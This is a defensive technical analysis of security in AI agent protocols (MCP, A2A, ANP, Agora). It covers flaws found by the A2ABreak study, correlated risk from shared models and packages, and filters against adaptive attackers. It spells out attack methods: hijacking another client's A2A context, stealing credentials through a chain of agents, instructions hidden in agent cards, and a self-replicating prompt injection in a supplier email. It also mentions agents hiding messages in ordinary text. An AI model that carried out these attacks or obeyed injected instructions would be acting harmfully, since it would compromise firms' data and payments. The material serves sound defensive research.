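| Remote server without a login | No, because the operator could require one | The operator; the maintainers could also make logins the default |
| Login code sent to the wrong authorization server | Yes, until July 2026 | Operators of authorization servers, by naming themselves |
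| Token with too much access | Mostly no, because the rules advise narrow scopes | Server developers and whoever grants the access |
| Tool that changes after approval | Probably yes | The maintainers, and hosts in the meantime |
| Text from one server that misdirects another's tools | Unclear, because no complete remedy exists | Model developers and hosts |
| Commands supplied by strangers | Probably no | Developers of the affected products and of the official kit |

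So the charge is too broad, but it has some basis. MCP's designers made several protections optional, so the protocol is often insecure by default even where its rules are sound.

The July revision was still current in September 2026, according to WorkOS. The Model Context Protocol project has listed only minor changes since then, such as a newer draft of the standard for client metadata documents. None of them adds a rule on renewed approval or changes how the kit starts local servers. A firm that wants either protection has to get it from its host or add it itself.

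## Delegating work to agents run by others

When the invoice assistant calls the mail server, the firm's host can read the call first and refuse it. The firm can inspect less when the assistant asks another company's agent whether an invoice carries the right tax. The assistant sends a question with some invoice details and later receives an answer, but the firm can't see the work in between.

A2A, the protocol for such requests, began at Google in April 2025 and reached version 1.0 in March 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation, which has hosted the project since August 2026, describes three basic objects besides the Agent Card. A message carries text, files or structured data. A task is a unit of work with its own identifier and state, and an artifact is what the task produces.

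### An exchange from start to finish

Lotfi and colleagues divide an A2A exchange into six stages. In the tax check, they work like this:

1. **Discovery.** The invoice assistant fetches the tax agent's card, usually from a standard address on the tax company's website.
2. **Authentication.** The assistant logs in by a method the card lists. An early version of the specification from Google puts the credential in the header of every request and leaves it to the client to obtain one.
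3. **Initiation.** The assistant sends its question. The tax agent either answers at once or opens a task.
4. **Task execution.** The tax agent works on the task. Meanwhile the assistant can ask for progress, keep a connection open for updates, or supply an address for notifications.
5. **Interruption.** The tax agent may pause to ask for missing information or for authorization it lacks. It resumes after the reply, and can pause again as often as it likes.
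6. **Termination.** The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected.

Several tasks can share a context, which is a longer conversation with its own identifier. The tax agent may use the context to remember earlier invoices.

Each login covers only the two agents in a connection. If the tax agent asks another agent for help, it logs in to that agent under its own name.

### Why the other agent's work stays hidden

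Because Google built opacity into A2A, a company can sell an agent's services without revealing how the agent works, and the client doesn't have to understand the company's software.

*What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) describes why Eon, a cloud data company, needed such an arrangement. Eon's assistant has about twenty specialist agents inside one program, connected by ordinary function calls. But Eon also wanted customers to be able to add their own agents, whose code Eon would never see. It could only call those agents from outside, through a contract that neither side had written specifically for the other.

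The client can't verify how the other agent reached its answer. In Schifter's example, an agent reports that 41,203 tasks succeeded last week, but the reader can't tell which data the agent used, how recent they were, or what it counted as a success. Eon therefore wrote an extension that sends this information with the answer.

A tax agent could cite the rule it applied and the date of its tax tables. An employee could then look up the rule and catch many honest mistakes and some dishonest answers, but would not learn what else the agent did with the invoice.

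### Does the host control an MCP server?

Lotfi and colleagues contrast these opaque agents with MCP servers, which they describe as "subordinate tool providers under full host control". That is roughly true of a local server in a sealed environment, but with a remote server the host controls only whether to call it and what to send. The remote tool may even have another agent behind it. They mention in their background section that MCP now extends to cloud-hosted deployments, which makes the claim of "full" control hard to defend.

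A host can still check more before sending an MCP call than before sending an A2A message. An MCP call names its tool, so the host can allow a mail search and block a payment. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) notes that an A2A message has no field for the skill the client wants. The receiving agent infers the skill from the text, so the host can't permit or block operations by name.

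AGNTCY, a project that develops identity software for agents, suggests an extension in which the client declares the operation it is requesting. The declaration could only narrow the client's existing permissions; otherwise a client could grant itself new ones by declaring them. No such extension exists yet, and it would still rely on the receiving agent to stay within the declared operation.

Schifter distinguishes MCP servers from A2A agents by who interprets the data. An MCP server typically returns records for the calling agent to interpret, whereas an A2A agent returns its own interpretation. The tax agent therefore has more discretion than a remote mail server, even though the firm controls neither company's computers.

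### How A2ABreak searched for flaws

A2ABreak (Lotfi et al., September 2026) searches version 1.0.0 of the A2A specification for attacks that meet its strict test for a protocol-level flaw.

The researchers used language models to extract 929 statements from the specification. Only 283 described a state, such as a task waiting for input, or a change from one state to another. The rest mostly defined data fields. The software used the 283 statements to build a finite-state machine, a map of every condition an exchange can be in and every event that moves it to another. The first version had 38 states and 245 transitions. Merging duplicates and removing states that didn't belong to the protocol left 37 states and 76 transitions.

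A model then searched this map for weak points, such as a sensitive step with no permission check. Five searches produced 17 candidate flaws. For each candidate, an automated check tried to trace the attack through the map, tested whether each step obeyed the rules, and searched the specification for a rule that would prevent the attack. It rejected only one candidate. Three of the researchers reviewed the other 16 and found one duplicate and four attacks that existing rules already prevented, which left 11 flaws.

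The reported precision of 73.3% measures the automated search. Of the 15 distinct candidates that reached human review, 11 passed, and the paper published only those 11 as flaws. The reviewers were the paper's own authors, who report no independent check of their judgements.

The paper also reports an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision and recall. With a precision of 73.3%, that score requires a recall of 100%, which assumes that the search missed no flaws. Nobody has an independent list of A2A's flaws to test that assumption. On 14 older protocols with known state machines, the method recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions, so its map of A2A may also have gaps.

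The map seems to help. Given only the specification, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed nine attacks over two runs. All nine failed the same checks, mainly because existing rules prevented them.

| Stage | Flaws that A2ABreak found |
|---|---|
| Discovery | Nobody verifies advertised skills; the rules for trusting a card's signing key have a gap |
| Authentication | None |
| Initiation | A client can enter another client's context |
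| Task execution | Updates can continue after a client loses access; pieces of a result lack an integrity check; a permission can change between the check and the action; agents can send notifications to an unverified address |
| Interruption | Authorization can grow along a chain; identity disappears along a chain; agents that delegate in a circle can wait for each other forever; a paused task has no time limit |
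| Termination | None |

The researchers formally verified three of these flaws, concerning contexts, identity and skills. For each, they wrote a small mathematical model that included A2A's existing protections, and a software search found a sequence of steps that broke the security goal. When they added their proposed repair to the model, the goal held. This is good evidence that the reasoning is sound, provided the models describe the specification correctly.

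### Contexts without an owner

Suppose the tax agent keeps one context for the firm, in which it remembers suppliers and earlier answers. A client may start a new task in an existing context by sending the context's identifier. A2A ties each task to the client that created it, but it has no such rule for contexts. Another customer of the tax company could exploit this:

1. The attacker logs in with his own valid account.
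2. He sends a message with the firm's context identifier and no task identifier.
3. The tax agent opens a new task for him in the firm's context and answers with the firm's history in view.

An attacker could ask the agent which suppliers came up last month. The attacker could also claim that a certain supplier is exempt from tax, and the agent might apply the exemption to the firm's next invoice.

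The attacker needs to know the identifier. Guessing it is hopeless if the tax agent generates long random identifiers, but developers don't necessarily guard them like passwords. In *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, Ghumare (2026) advises labelling monitoring records with task and context identifiers. The labels help developers trace faults, but anyone who can read the records learns the identifiers.

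Some identifiers are also less random than others. Schifter's team builds them from the names of the application, user and session, and the remote agent extracts the user's identity from them. She says this works because Eon owns both ends of the connection. In a service open to strangers, such identifiers might be easier to guess, and an attacker could forge one to impersonate another user. MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks* describes a safer practice in which each intermediary generates new identifiers for the requests it receives, so each identifier covers a conversation between only two agents.

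Lotfi and colleagues propose that an agent should record which client created a context and deny everyone else access unless the owner has agreed to share it.

They describe all 11 flaws as new, but this one was already public. In March 2026 the GitHub user amit-raut reported it in the official Python software kit and offered a patch with an optional ownership check, in *fix(security): SSRF via AgentCard URL and context ID Injection*. One of the project's contributors replied that the protocol doesn't tie a context to a single user and that each agent's developer is responsible for authorization for contexts. Another explained in April that the kit stores nothing by context identifier. An agent that does store data this way can see who the caller is and make its own check.

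The second contributor also corrected "a few bad patterns" in the project's sample code. This weakens the case for leaving the check to developers, because many of them start from the samples.

This is either a flaw in the protocol or a bug in certain agents, depending on how one reads the specification. Lotfi and colleagues read its authorization rules as covering only operations on tasks. AGNTCY reads the same section as requiring a check on every A2A operation. If AGNTCY is right, an agent that lets a stranger into the firm's context may already violate the specification. An explicit rule on who may use a context would remove the ambiguity.

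### Identity lost along a chain

A chain of agents creates a harder problem. Suppose the tax agent's operator is dishonest, and the tax agent needs help from a filing agent, run by a third company, that can look up records in the firm's account at the tax office.

1. An employee asks the invoice assistant to check an invoice, and the assistant passes the question to the tax agent.
2. The tax agent asks the filing agent for help and logs in under its own name. A2A doesn't tell the filing agent that the request began with the employee.
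3. The filing agent needs access to the firm's tax account, so it pauses its task and asks for authorization.
4. The tax agent pauses its own task and passes the request up to the assistant, which passes it to the employee.
5. The employee sees a request that appears to come from the firm's own assistant, and obtains a credential from the tax office.
6. The credential travels down the chain. The tax agent's operator keeps a copy and uses it later.

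A2A doesn't require the request to identify the filing agent or give the number of agents it has passed through. A paused task can include an explanation in ordinary language, but a dishonest intermediate agent could rewrite it. The tax office also receives no information about the chain, so it can't judge whether to issue the credential.

The specification partly addresses this danger. As Ghumare explains, credentials should travel by a separate channel that the requesting agent controls, because every agent in a chain can read what passes through it. But Lotfi and colleagues argue that nobody can safely deliver a credential to an agent that the protocol hasn't identified. The employee could refuse to send the credential through the assistant, but would then have no reliable way to find out where to send it.

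Teams have already had to work around the missing user identity for reasons unrelated to attacks. At Eon, the meaning of "active customer" can depend on the employee's team and region. The remote agent therefore has to know who is asking, so Schifter and her colleagues put the user's identity in the context identifier. A Microsoft developer blog (2026) describes putting a user ID in the message's metadata instead. Either method can work between agents that trust each other, but an unsigned identity doesn't prove to other agents who the user is.

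Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed token that records the person who started the request and every agent it has passed through. The employee would then see that the filing agent wanted access and that the request had come through the tax agent. The tax office could issue a credential that works only at its own service and only for the filing agent. The filing agent would have to prove that it held a particular secret key to use the credential, so the tax agent couldn't use a copy, as it could with a bearer token.

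Several groups are working on parts of this:

- A draft submitted to the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, would attach short-lived signed tokens to A2A calls. The underlying token system was designed for use within a trusted domain, so it doesn't by itself cover a firm and two outside companies.
- Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski (2026), in *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose credentials limited to one task, along with signed messages that stay verifiable as they pass between agents. Their design also needs a shared ledger of identities.
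- The A2A project itself created a repository in May 2026 for a2aproject's *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026), which it labels experimental.

A signed chain works only if every agent preserves it, which is a good reason to make it part of the protocol. Even then, the tax agent could misuse the invoice details it legitimately receives.

### Skills that nobody attests

The tax agent's card might advertise a skill called "VAT check for all EU countries". The skill's name, description and tags are self-reported, and A2A has no procedure for testing them. A dishonest company could publish such a card without any tax software. Its agent would accept the invoices, keep their details and reply that the tax is correct. This would break no protocol rules, and the invoice assistant would treat the reply as genuine.

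The wording of a card also influences which agent gets the work. Eon turns each card into a tool description for its assistant, which then decides when to use an agent based on what Schifter calls "an agent's own words about itself". An agent could exaggerate in its card to attract more requests, or hide an instruction there, as in tool poisoning. Eon lets customers restrict the assistant to agents that a user names, which limits the damage from exaggerated descriptions.

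An A2A card can carry a digital signature, but a valid signature only confirms who published the card and that nobody has altered it since. Even this depends on where the client gets the key. In Ghumare's signing example, the signature includes the key's address, so an impostor could sign a forged card with their own key, give that key's address, and the signature would still verify. Clients therefore need a list of keys or publishers they already trust.

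Lotfi and colleagues propose that an independent party attest to an agent's skill. The attestation would name the agent, the skill, the signing key and an expiry date. Clients would have to check it before delegating sensitive work, using an attester's key from their own settings and never from the agent's card. For the tax agent, the attester might be a professional body that had tested it on sample invoices.

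AGNTCY already offers a signed badge that can contain an agent's whole card. The badge establishes where the card came from, but not whether the card's claims are true.

This seems the weakest of the three cases for calling something a flaw in the protocol. A communication standard can carry an attestation that an agent is competent, but someone outside the standard has to test the agent. A tax agent that passes the test could still steal invoice details, and the attestation goes out of date when the agent changes. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that it also wouldn't cover the agent's behaviour at run time.

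### What this means for agents in use

Lotfi and colleagues analysed the specification, not deployed systems, and they report no case of anyone exploiting these flaws. A particular agent may be safer than the specification because its developers added an ownership check, or less safe because they left out a required check. It may also use a different version of the specification. Eon was still on version 0.3 in August 2026, and the official JavaScript kit didn't fully support version 1.0 until July.

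The Agentic AI Foundation says in *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) that over 150 organisations back the A2A protocol and that it is in production use in finance, supply chains and other fields. The number of backers doesn't show how many agents accept work from strangers or pass it on to other companies, a figure that matters more for these attacks.

None of the production failures that Schifter reports involved an attacker. In one, the remote agent's error arrived with no text, and the software dropped it. The assistant did not detect the failure and answered from the information it already had. The invoice assistant could similarly tell an employee that the tax is correct when the tax check had failed. Its host should accept a tax result only if the task's final status is "completed", and should report any other final status to the employee.

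Lotfi and colleagues reported the context and identity flaws to the A2A maintainers and proposed fixes. They say the project's steering committee has responded and is working with them, but the committee doesn't seem to have published its response. In April 2026, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* listed security best practices among the project's plans.

According to AGNTCY, a recent draft of the specification warns that a pause for authorization doesn't itself grant permission for anything, and that agents can't assume a credential obtained during the pause covers later messages in the same task. But the draft leaves the scope, lifetime and cancellation of the permission to the agent's developers, the issuer of the credential or an extension. It is unclear whether any of this text responds to A2ABreak. The draft doesn't supply the signed record of the chain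 that Lotfi and colleagues ask for.

The firm can reduce its exposure without waiting for a new version. Since it already knows which company it hired, it can configure the tax agent's address and signing key by hand. It can send the amounts, countries and type of goods but leave out bank details, and start a new context for each invoice so that a leaked identifier reveals little. If the tax office needs to authorize another company, an employee should log in there directly and check which company is asking, and the assistant should never pass on the credential.

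### ANP and Agora

Other agent communication protocols handle identity and language differently. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares MCP and A2A with two of them, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and Agora.

ANP builds identity into its lowest layer. Each agent has a decentralised identifier, which lets others verify its keys without relying on a central authority. Agents on different platforms can also encrypt their messages end to end. A second layer lets them negotiate which protocol to use, and a third handles discovery and the work itself. If the invoice assistant used ANP, it would have a standard way to verify which agent it was talking to. Verifying that agent's identity wouldn't show who had started a request several agents earlier, or whether the tax agent could really check VAT.

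Agora lets agents agree on their own rules of communication. They write these rules in Protocol Documents, which other agents can find and reuse even if they have had no earlier contact with whoever wrote them. For example, the invoice assistant and the tax agent might agree on a fixed format for tax questions instead of discussing each one in ordinary language. This is risky because an agent that adopts a stranger's document lets that stranger's text shape its behaviour. Anbiaee and colleagues note that Agora's design assumes cooperative agents and defines no explicit threat model.

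| | A2A | ANP | Agora |
|---|---|---|---|
| How agents establish identity | A login at each connection; optional signatures on cards | Decentralised identifiers | Not a focus of the design |
| How they agree on a format | The specification fixes it | They negotiate | They write and share Protocol Documents |
| Security evidence | A2ABreak's analysis of the specification | Mostly threats inferred from the design and the literature | Mostly threats inferred from the design and the literature |

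The study appeared in February 2026, a month before A2A reached version 1.0. It identifies 12 risks across the four protocols and rates them qualitatively by likelihood and impact. The threats come from earlier publications, and the study's one experiment covers only MCP. Anbiaee and colleagues say that ANP and Agora lack rigorous security assessments and tests against attackers.

Researchers have examined A2A's specification more closely than ANP's or Agora's, and a similar search of those two might find just as many flaws. A2A's longer list of known flaws therefore doesn't show that it is the least safe of the three. For the tax check, the firm would do better to choose based on which protections the tax company has actually switched on.

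## Shared dependence across the agent ecosystem

Even a careful tax company may depend on the same components as the firm that hires it. Its tax agent might run on the same model as the firm's invoice assistant, and A2A doesn't require the tax company to disclose which model it uses. Many other firms may also use that model, along with the same MCP software development kit and popular packages.

Suppose the firm relies on the tax agent as a second check for forged invoices. If each agent misses one forgery in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss about one in a hundred. But if they share a model and miss the same forgeries, one in ten will still get past both, so the second check will add nothing.

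### How many agents use the same models

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. Twelve are chat applications with tools, thirteen are platforms for automating office work, and five mainly operate a browser or a whole device. Nearly all rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Apart from those three companies, only Chinese developers run their own models. Twenty agents support MCP and six support A2A.

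The index counts each product once, however many people use it, and leaves out specialised agents and those that companies use only internally. It therefore doesn't show what share of all agent use depends on each model family. Each family also includes many versions, which can differ greatly in how well they resist attacks. A flaw in one Claude model therefore won't necessarily affect every product built on Claude.

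Nine of the 30 agents let the user choose between model providers. This helps if one provider has an outage or raises its prices. It may help less against prompt injection, because attacks can carry over from one model to another, as they did in CAISI's public contest.

Staufer and colleagues point out that concentration also helps evaluators, who can focus on a handful of models. But other firms benefit only if the evaluators publish what they find.

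### What developers disclose about testing

For each agent, the researchers looked for public information on eight safety topics, such as sandboxing and evaluations. They found none for 135 of the 240 entries, each of which covers one topic for one agent. Developers of 25 agents had published no results from their own safety tests. The researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23 agents, and the index documents such testing only for Claude, ChatGPT and Codex.

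Readers may learn little even when a company reports that a security test took place. HubSpot had an outside company try to break into its Breeze agents but published neither the method nor the results.

The researchers relied on public documents, so a developer may have tested an agent even if its entry is empty. They gave every developer four weeks to correct the entries, and only four developers sent substantive comments. Private tests may have made some of these agents safer, but they don't help a firm choose an agent.

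Many published tests cover only the model, not the agent's tools and permissions. Only four agents had agent-specific system cards (developers' reports on a system's abilities and risks).

### Accumulation, correlation and cascade

Accumulation means that one firm's risk grows as it adds components. Correlation means that many firms tend to fail together, for instance because they share a component. In a cascade, one failure causes others, such as when a compromised agent sends malicious instructions to the agents it works with.

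If the invoice assistant has 20 components, each with an independent 1% chance of compromise in a year, the chance that none is compromised is 0.99²⁰, or 81.8%, so the chance of at least one compromise is 18.2%. The 1% figure is an assumption, but small risks add up here just as they do when a firm connects several MCP servers.

Now suppose there are 100 such firms, and that a compromised component affects every firm that uses it.

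| Arrangement | Yearly risk for each firm | Average number of firms affected per year | Chance that all 100 are affected in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm has its own 20 components | 18.2% | 18.2 | Practically zero |
| Each firm has 19 of its own, and all share one | 18.2% | 18.2 | About 1% |
| All firms share the same 20 | 18.2% | 18.2 | 18.2% |

If 100 firms used separate components, between about 11 and 26 of them would be compromised in most years. If they all shared the same 20 components, no firm would be compromised in about four years out of five, but all 100 would be compromised at once in the remaining years. Each firm's own risk is the same in both cases, so a firm that looks only at that risk can't see the difference.

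If security companies can help 30 firms in a year, they can almost always meet demand when the 100 firms use separate components. But if the firms share a component and all 100 need help at once, 70 have to wait. An insurer that covers all 100 would similarly struggle to pay all their claims at once.

The table assumes the worst case, in which a compromise reaches every user of a shared component. In practice, it may reach only some. For example, LiteLLM's malicious releases of March 2026 did not reach firms that installed nothing while the releases were available. If half of the firms stay on an older version, a malicious update affects at most 50 firms at first, though the firms that wait also get security fixes later.

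Shared components have already exposed multiple agent systems to the same risks. The hijacked npm packages "debug" and "chalk" exposed many MCP servers at once through the official software kit, and several products inherited the same unsafe default for starting local servers.

### Attacks that spread from agent to agent

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025) argues that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. If so, testing each agent separately isn't enough for a firm to establish that the group is safe.

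In an experiment on generating vulnerable code, Jones and colleagues (2024) divided the work between Claude 3 Opus, which was capable but refused harmful requests, and Llama 2 70B, a weaker model whose safeguards had been broken. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. The experiment shows that testing one model can miss what an attacker can do with two. It is weaker evidence about combinations of safe agents, since one of the models had already lost its safeguards.

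A cascade can begin with an ordinary prompt injection. Suppose a supplier's email contains an instruction to copy the instruction itself into every outgoing message. The invoice assistant follows it and sends the text to the tax agent, which passes it to its other customers' agents. Those customers have had no contact with the attacker and receive the message from a company they trust.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite several experiments on this kind of spread. Lee and Tiwari found that compromised agents automatically forwarded malicious instructions. Gu and colleagues (2024) found that a single malicious image could infect up to a million agents, and that the number of steps required grew only logarithmically with the number of agents. If infections double each round, for example, reaching a million agents takes about 20 rounds.

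Whether an outbreak grows depends on how many other agents each compromised agent infects. If the average is 0.9, an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or about ten agents in total, and then dies out. If the average is 1.8, the outbreak will probably keep growing until it runs out of agents to infect. A filter that blocks half of the malicious messages would reduce the average from 1.8 to 0.9. The same filter gives a single firm little protection from an attacker who keeps trying, so a defence can be much more useful to the whole group than to any one member.

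Peigné and colleagues (2025) tested defences in a simulated chemistry project run by several agents. Some defences limited the spread of malicious instructions but also made the agents cooperate less efficiently.

Errors can accumulate along a chain of agents without any attacker. In an experiment by Hammond and colleagues (2025), GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. The share of factual questions it could answer from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, an average loss of roughly 6% per rewrite, which would be easy to overlook. GPT-3.5 is an old model and the task invited changes, so current agents may lose much less information when they pass on an invoice.

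These experiments show that harmful text can spread between models, but not how often it would spread between real companies' agents. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say they are trying to anticipate attacks that are possible but not yet widely observed. The Shai-Hulud worm has already reached MCP-themed packages, but it spreads by running code and doesn't need to persuade a model to do anything.

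### Infrastructure for tracing and stopping harm

A firm can make only its own agent more resistant. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes systems outside the agents, much as roads have traffic lights as well as trained drivers. It groups these systems by three functions.

| Function | Proposed infrastructure | Possible use with the invoice assistant |
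|---|---|---|
| Attribution: linking actions and properties to an agent or the people responsible for it | Identity binding, certification, agent IDs | A supplier can find out which firm is responsible for the assistant |
| Interaction: shaping how agents deal with others | Agent channels, oversight layers, inter-agent communication, commitment devices | A bank handles agents' payments separately and can suspend them during an outbreak |
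| Response: detecting and remedying harm | Incident reporting, rollbacks | The bank reverses a payment that a hijacked assistant made |

Their definition excludes changes to the agent itself, such as better training. It also excludes laws, regulation, and the memory and cloud computing an agent needs to run. The infrastructure could help trace or reverse the harm from a flaw in a shared model, but it wouldn't remove the flaw.

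Chan and colleagues catalogue proposed systems but did not build any of them or measure their effect on harm, though they draw on experience with older technology. Much of their discussion of weaknesses concerns three of the proposals.

An agent ID is a unique identifier for one running copy of an agent, along with any information its makers attach. If ten firms each noticed one strange message, each might dismiss it as a small mistake, but a common ID would show that all ten came from the same agent. IDs could also link an agent to any sub-agents it creates to split up a harmful task. But criminals could steal IDs, or use leaked activity logs to find valuable targets.

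Secure IDs require some way to verify cryptographic keys, but Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that agents could use the same key system to authenticate messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. Dishonest agents could therefore cooperate in secret using infrastructure that helps investigators identify honest ones.

A certificate could state which tools an agent has or how it handles confidential data. Chan and colleagues warn that some of these claims may be impossible to verify, and that a claim can go out of date as the agent operates. Certifiers can also be careless. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often didn't perform the checks it claimed to. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Edelman, which found that websites certified by TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. A likely reason is that dubious websites had the most to gain from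 a certificate. If thousands of firms relied on one certifier of agents, its mistakes would become another correlated risk.

Communication systems can carry attacks as well as warnings. An agent could broadcast a warning about a newly discovered flaw, and a spammer could use the same feature. A directory of agents' addresses would help scammers as well as customers looking for a tax agent. A worm could travel through the same connections as legitimate requests, so Chan and colleagues think much depends on countermeasures such as the ability to block particular agents.

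### Which infrastructure is least mature

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, compares the three functions (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). It reports the most agreement on attribution, where developers increasingly use identity credentials designed for agents. Infrastructure for detecting and remedying harm is less mature. Most monitoring still happens inside individual systems, although standards for recording agents' activity are starting to appear.

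This is a serious gap for correlated attacks and cascades. The invoice assistant's logs and another firm's logs might each show one unusual message from the tax agent, but neither firm would know it was part of an outbreak unless someone compared the logs. Bengio and colleagues also list multi-agent systems and agents' supply chains among the areas where risk management practices still need research.

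Their ranking is expert judgement and doesn't measure how well the systems work. It also isn't fully independent of the other literature. The passage cites Chan and colleagues and follows their three functions, and Alan Chan was a contributor. Stephen Casper, one of the lead writers, was a senior author of the AI Agent Index.

The index's figures suggest that attribution is still far from standard practice. At the end of 2025, only seven of the 30 agents published stable identifying text and network addresses that websites could use to verify them. Six presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically. The agreement Bengio and colleagues describe seems to be more about what to build than what agents already use.

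### Do common protocols make agents safer?

The simplest argument for a common protocol is that it leaves less to check. If 30 agents each connect to 50 services through a separate connector for every pair, developers have to write and maintain 1,500 connectors. With a common protocol, they need only 80 implementations, one for each agent and service. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues add that standard interfaces make it easier to audit components separately and replace faulty ones. Such an audit can find a bad component without proving that the whole system is safe, so this point is consistent with their warning about combinations of safe agents.

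A common protocol also lets researchers study one document and maintainers fix problems in one place. Lotfi and colleagues could search a single specification for flaws that might affect every A2A agent, and MCP's maintainers could write one rule against sending login codes to the wrong server. If each company had used its own private protocol, outsiders might never have found these problems, and each company would have had to fix them separately.

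The opposing argument is that everyone who uses a common protocol inherits its flaws. An attacker who finds a way to exploit one agent can then try it on many others without learning a new system each time. Common protocols also connect companies that previously had no link, which gives cascading failures more routes to spread.

Repairs are slower than the first argument suggests because developers still have to adopt them. Eon, for example, still uses an old version of A2A. Chan and colleagues call the general problem lock-in. A company that leaves a common protocol loses contact with everyone still using it, and the first companies to move benefit little until enough others follow.

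Security flaws in a widely used protocol can take a long time to fix. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other how to route internet traffic, but the original protocol has no way to verify the routes that networks announce. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country, but it accidentally sent its routing information to other networks and brought YouTube down worldwide. Networks have been slow to adopt a version with verification, even though the danger is well known. Agent protocols are much newer, so they should be easier to change now than after another decade of use.

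Using many incompatible protocols might slow a worm down, but it would also make the worm harder to trace. Chan and colleagues note that one company's ID system might not recognise another's, and that a dominant company could profit from keeping it that way. If the invoice assistant and the tax agent used incompatible IDs, investigators could lose track of an attack when it passed from one company to the other.

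The evidence on both sides is mostly individual cases, which show that a common protocol can spread both flaws and repairs, but not which effect is larger. Maloyan and Namiot compared attacks with and without MCP, but on individual systems, and they couldn't count the private flaws that companies might have introduced if MCP didn't exist.

As a rough illustration, suppose all 100 firms share the same 20 components, and the extra scrutiny cuts each component's yearly risk from 1% to 0.1%. Each firm's yearly risk falls from 18.2% to 2.0%, and the average number of firms affected per year falls from about 18 to two. But because the firms share every component, all 100 are affected together about once every 50 years. The lower average is worth that risk if the firms can recover from such a year, but it may not be if they all process payments for hospitals.

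Firms can keep some of the benefits of a common protocol without all using the same software. Several of the clearest cases of inherited flaws came from shared packages and the official MCP kit rather than from the protocol's message rules. Independent implementations would limit how far a bug in any one of them could spread. But they would need more reviewers, and they wouldn't help with a flaw in the protocol itself, since every implementation that followed the rules would have it.

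## How much the general safeguards protect

A firm can't find every flaw in the components it shares with others, but it can limit what a bad component can do. General safeguards restrict the agent's powers, keep untrusted text from influencing its decisions, or have a person or another program check its actions. Thousands of test runs support some of them, but the evidence for others is little more than expert opinion.

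### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. The invoice assistant needs permission to read mail but not to delete it, and to pay known suppliers but not strangers.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives an invented example of a procurement agent with too much access. An organisation lets the agent use its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, then uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

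Suppose the firm's bank lets the assistant pay only accounts on file, up to €5,000 per payment and €20,000 per day. The same limits would apply whether the attack came through a backdoored model, a malicious router or a poisoned tool description. The bank or the accounts software has to enforce the limits, because the model may ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions.

This safeguard depends on the firm being able to predict what a task requires. It helps less when the task needs a dangerous combination of permissions, as when one coding session covers both public and private repositories. Large invoices and new suppliers also have to wait for an employee, and someone has to keep the permissions up to date.

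### Sandboxes

A sandbox restricts which files, programs and network addresses a program can reach. The NSA recommends sandboxing every tool that runs through MCP, using features already in Windows and Linux. It also recommends a proxy that allows outgoing connections only to listed addresses.

The malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 sent stolen credentials to a lookalike web address. The transfer would have failed at any firm that allowed its LiteLLM router to contact only its model providers. But a sandbox would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because the tool sent the stolen copies of emails through the same email service it needed for its normal work.

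Sandboxing works only if the sandbox has no holes and the harm requires something outside the permitted list. It can't stop a poisoned tool description, which works through other tools, or contain a remote server, whose code runs elsewhere. The main drawback is maintenance, because a tool that needs a new folder or address fails until someone allows it. The NSA gives no figures for how many attacks sandboxing prevents, but that gap matters less than it would for a newer safeguard because the technique is old and well understood.

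### Filters against attackers who adapt

Many products scan for injected instructions before the model acts on them. Developers often test these products on a fixed list of known attacks.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt. In one method, a language model proposed many versions of an attack, the researchers scored them, and the model then produced variations on the best ones. Some of the 12 defences aim to stop users from misusing a model, but these aim to stop prompt injection:

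| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text so the model can tell trusted from untrusted parts | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Flag suspicious text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Flags suspicious text | 71% |
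| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

The researchers gave their attack program the detectors' confidence scores and a lot of computing power, which someone emailing invoices to the firm wouldn't have. The percentages describe attacks refined over many attempts, so they don't measure the chance that a single email succeeds. But the more than 500 people in an attack contest together beat every defence they faced, even with limited feedback. On a shared set of scenarios, the contestants succeeded in 100% and the automated search in 69%.

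Many of the successful injections read like routine business notes, so a detector could catch them only by flagging many harmless messages too. Detectors are easy to install, and Nasr and colleagues still consider them useful against crude attacks. The firm could use one to reduce the number of attacks that reach the assistant, but it shouldn't let the assistant make a payment just because the detector raised no alarm.

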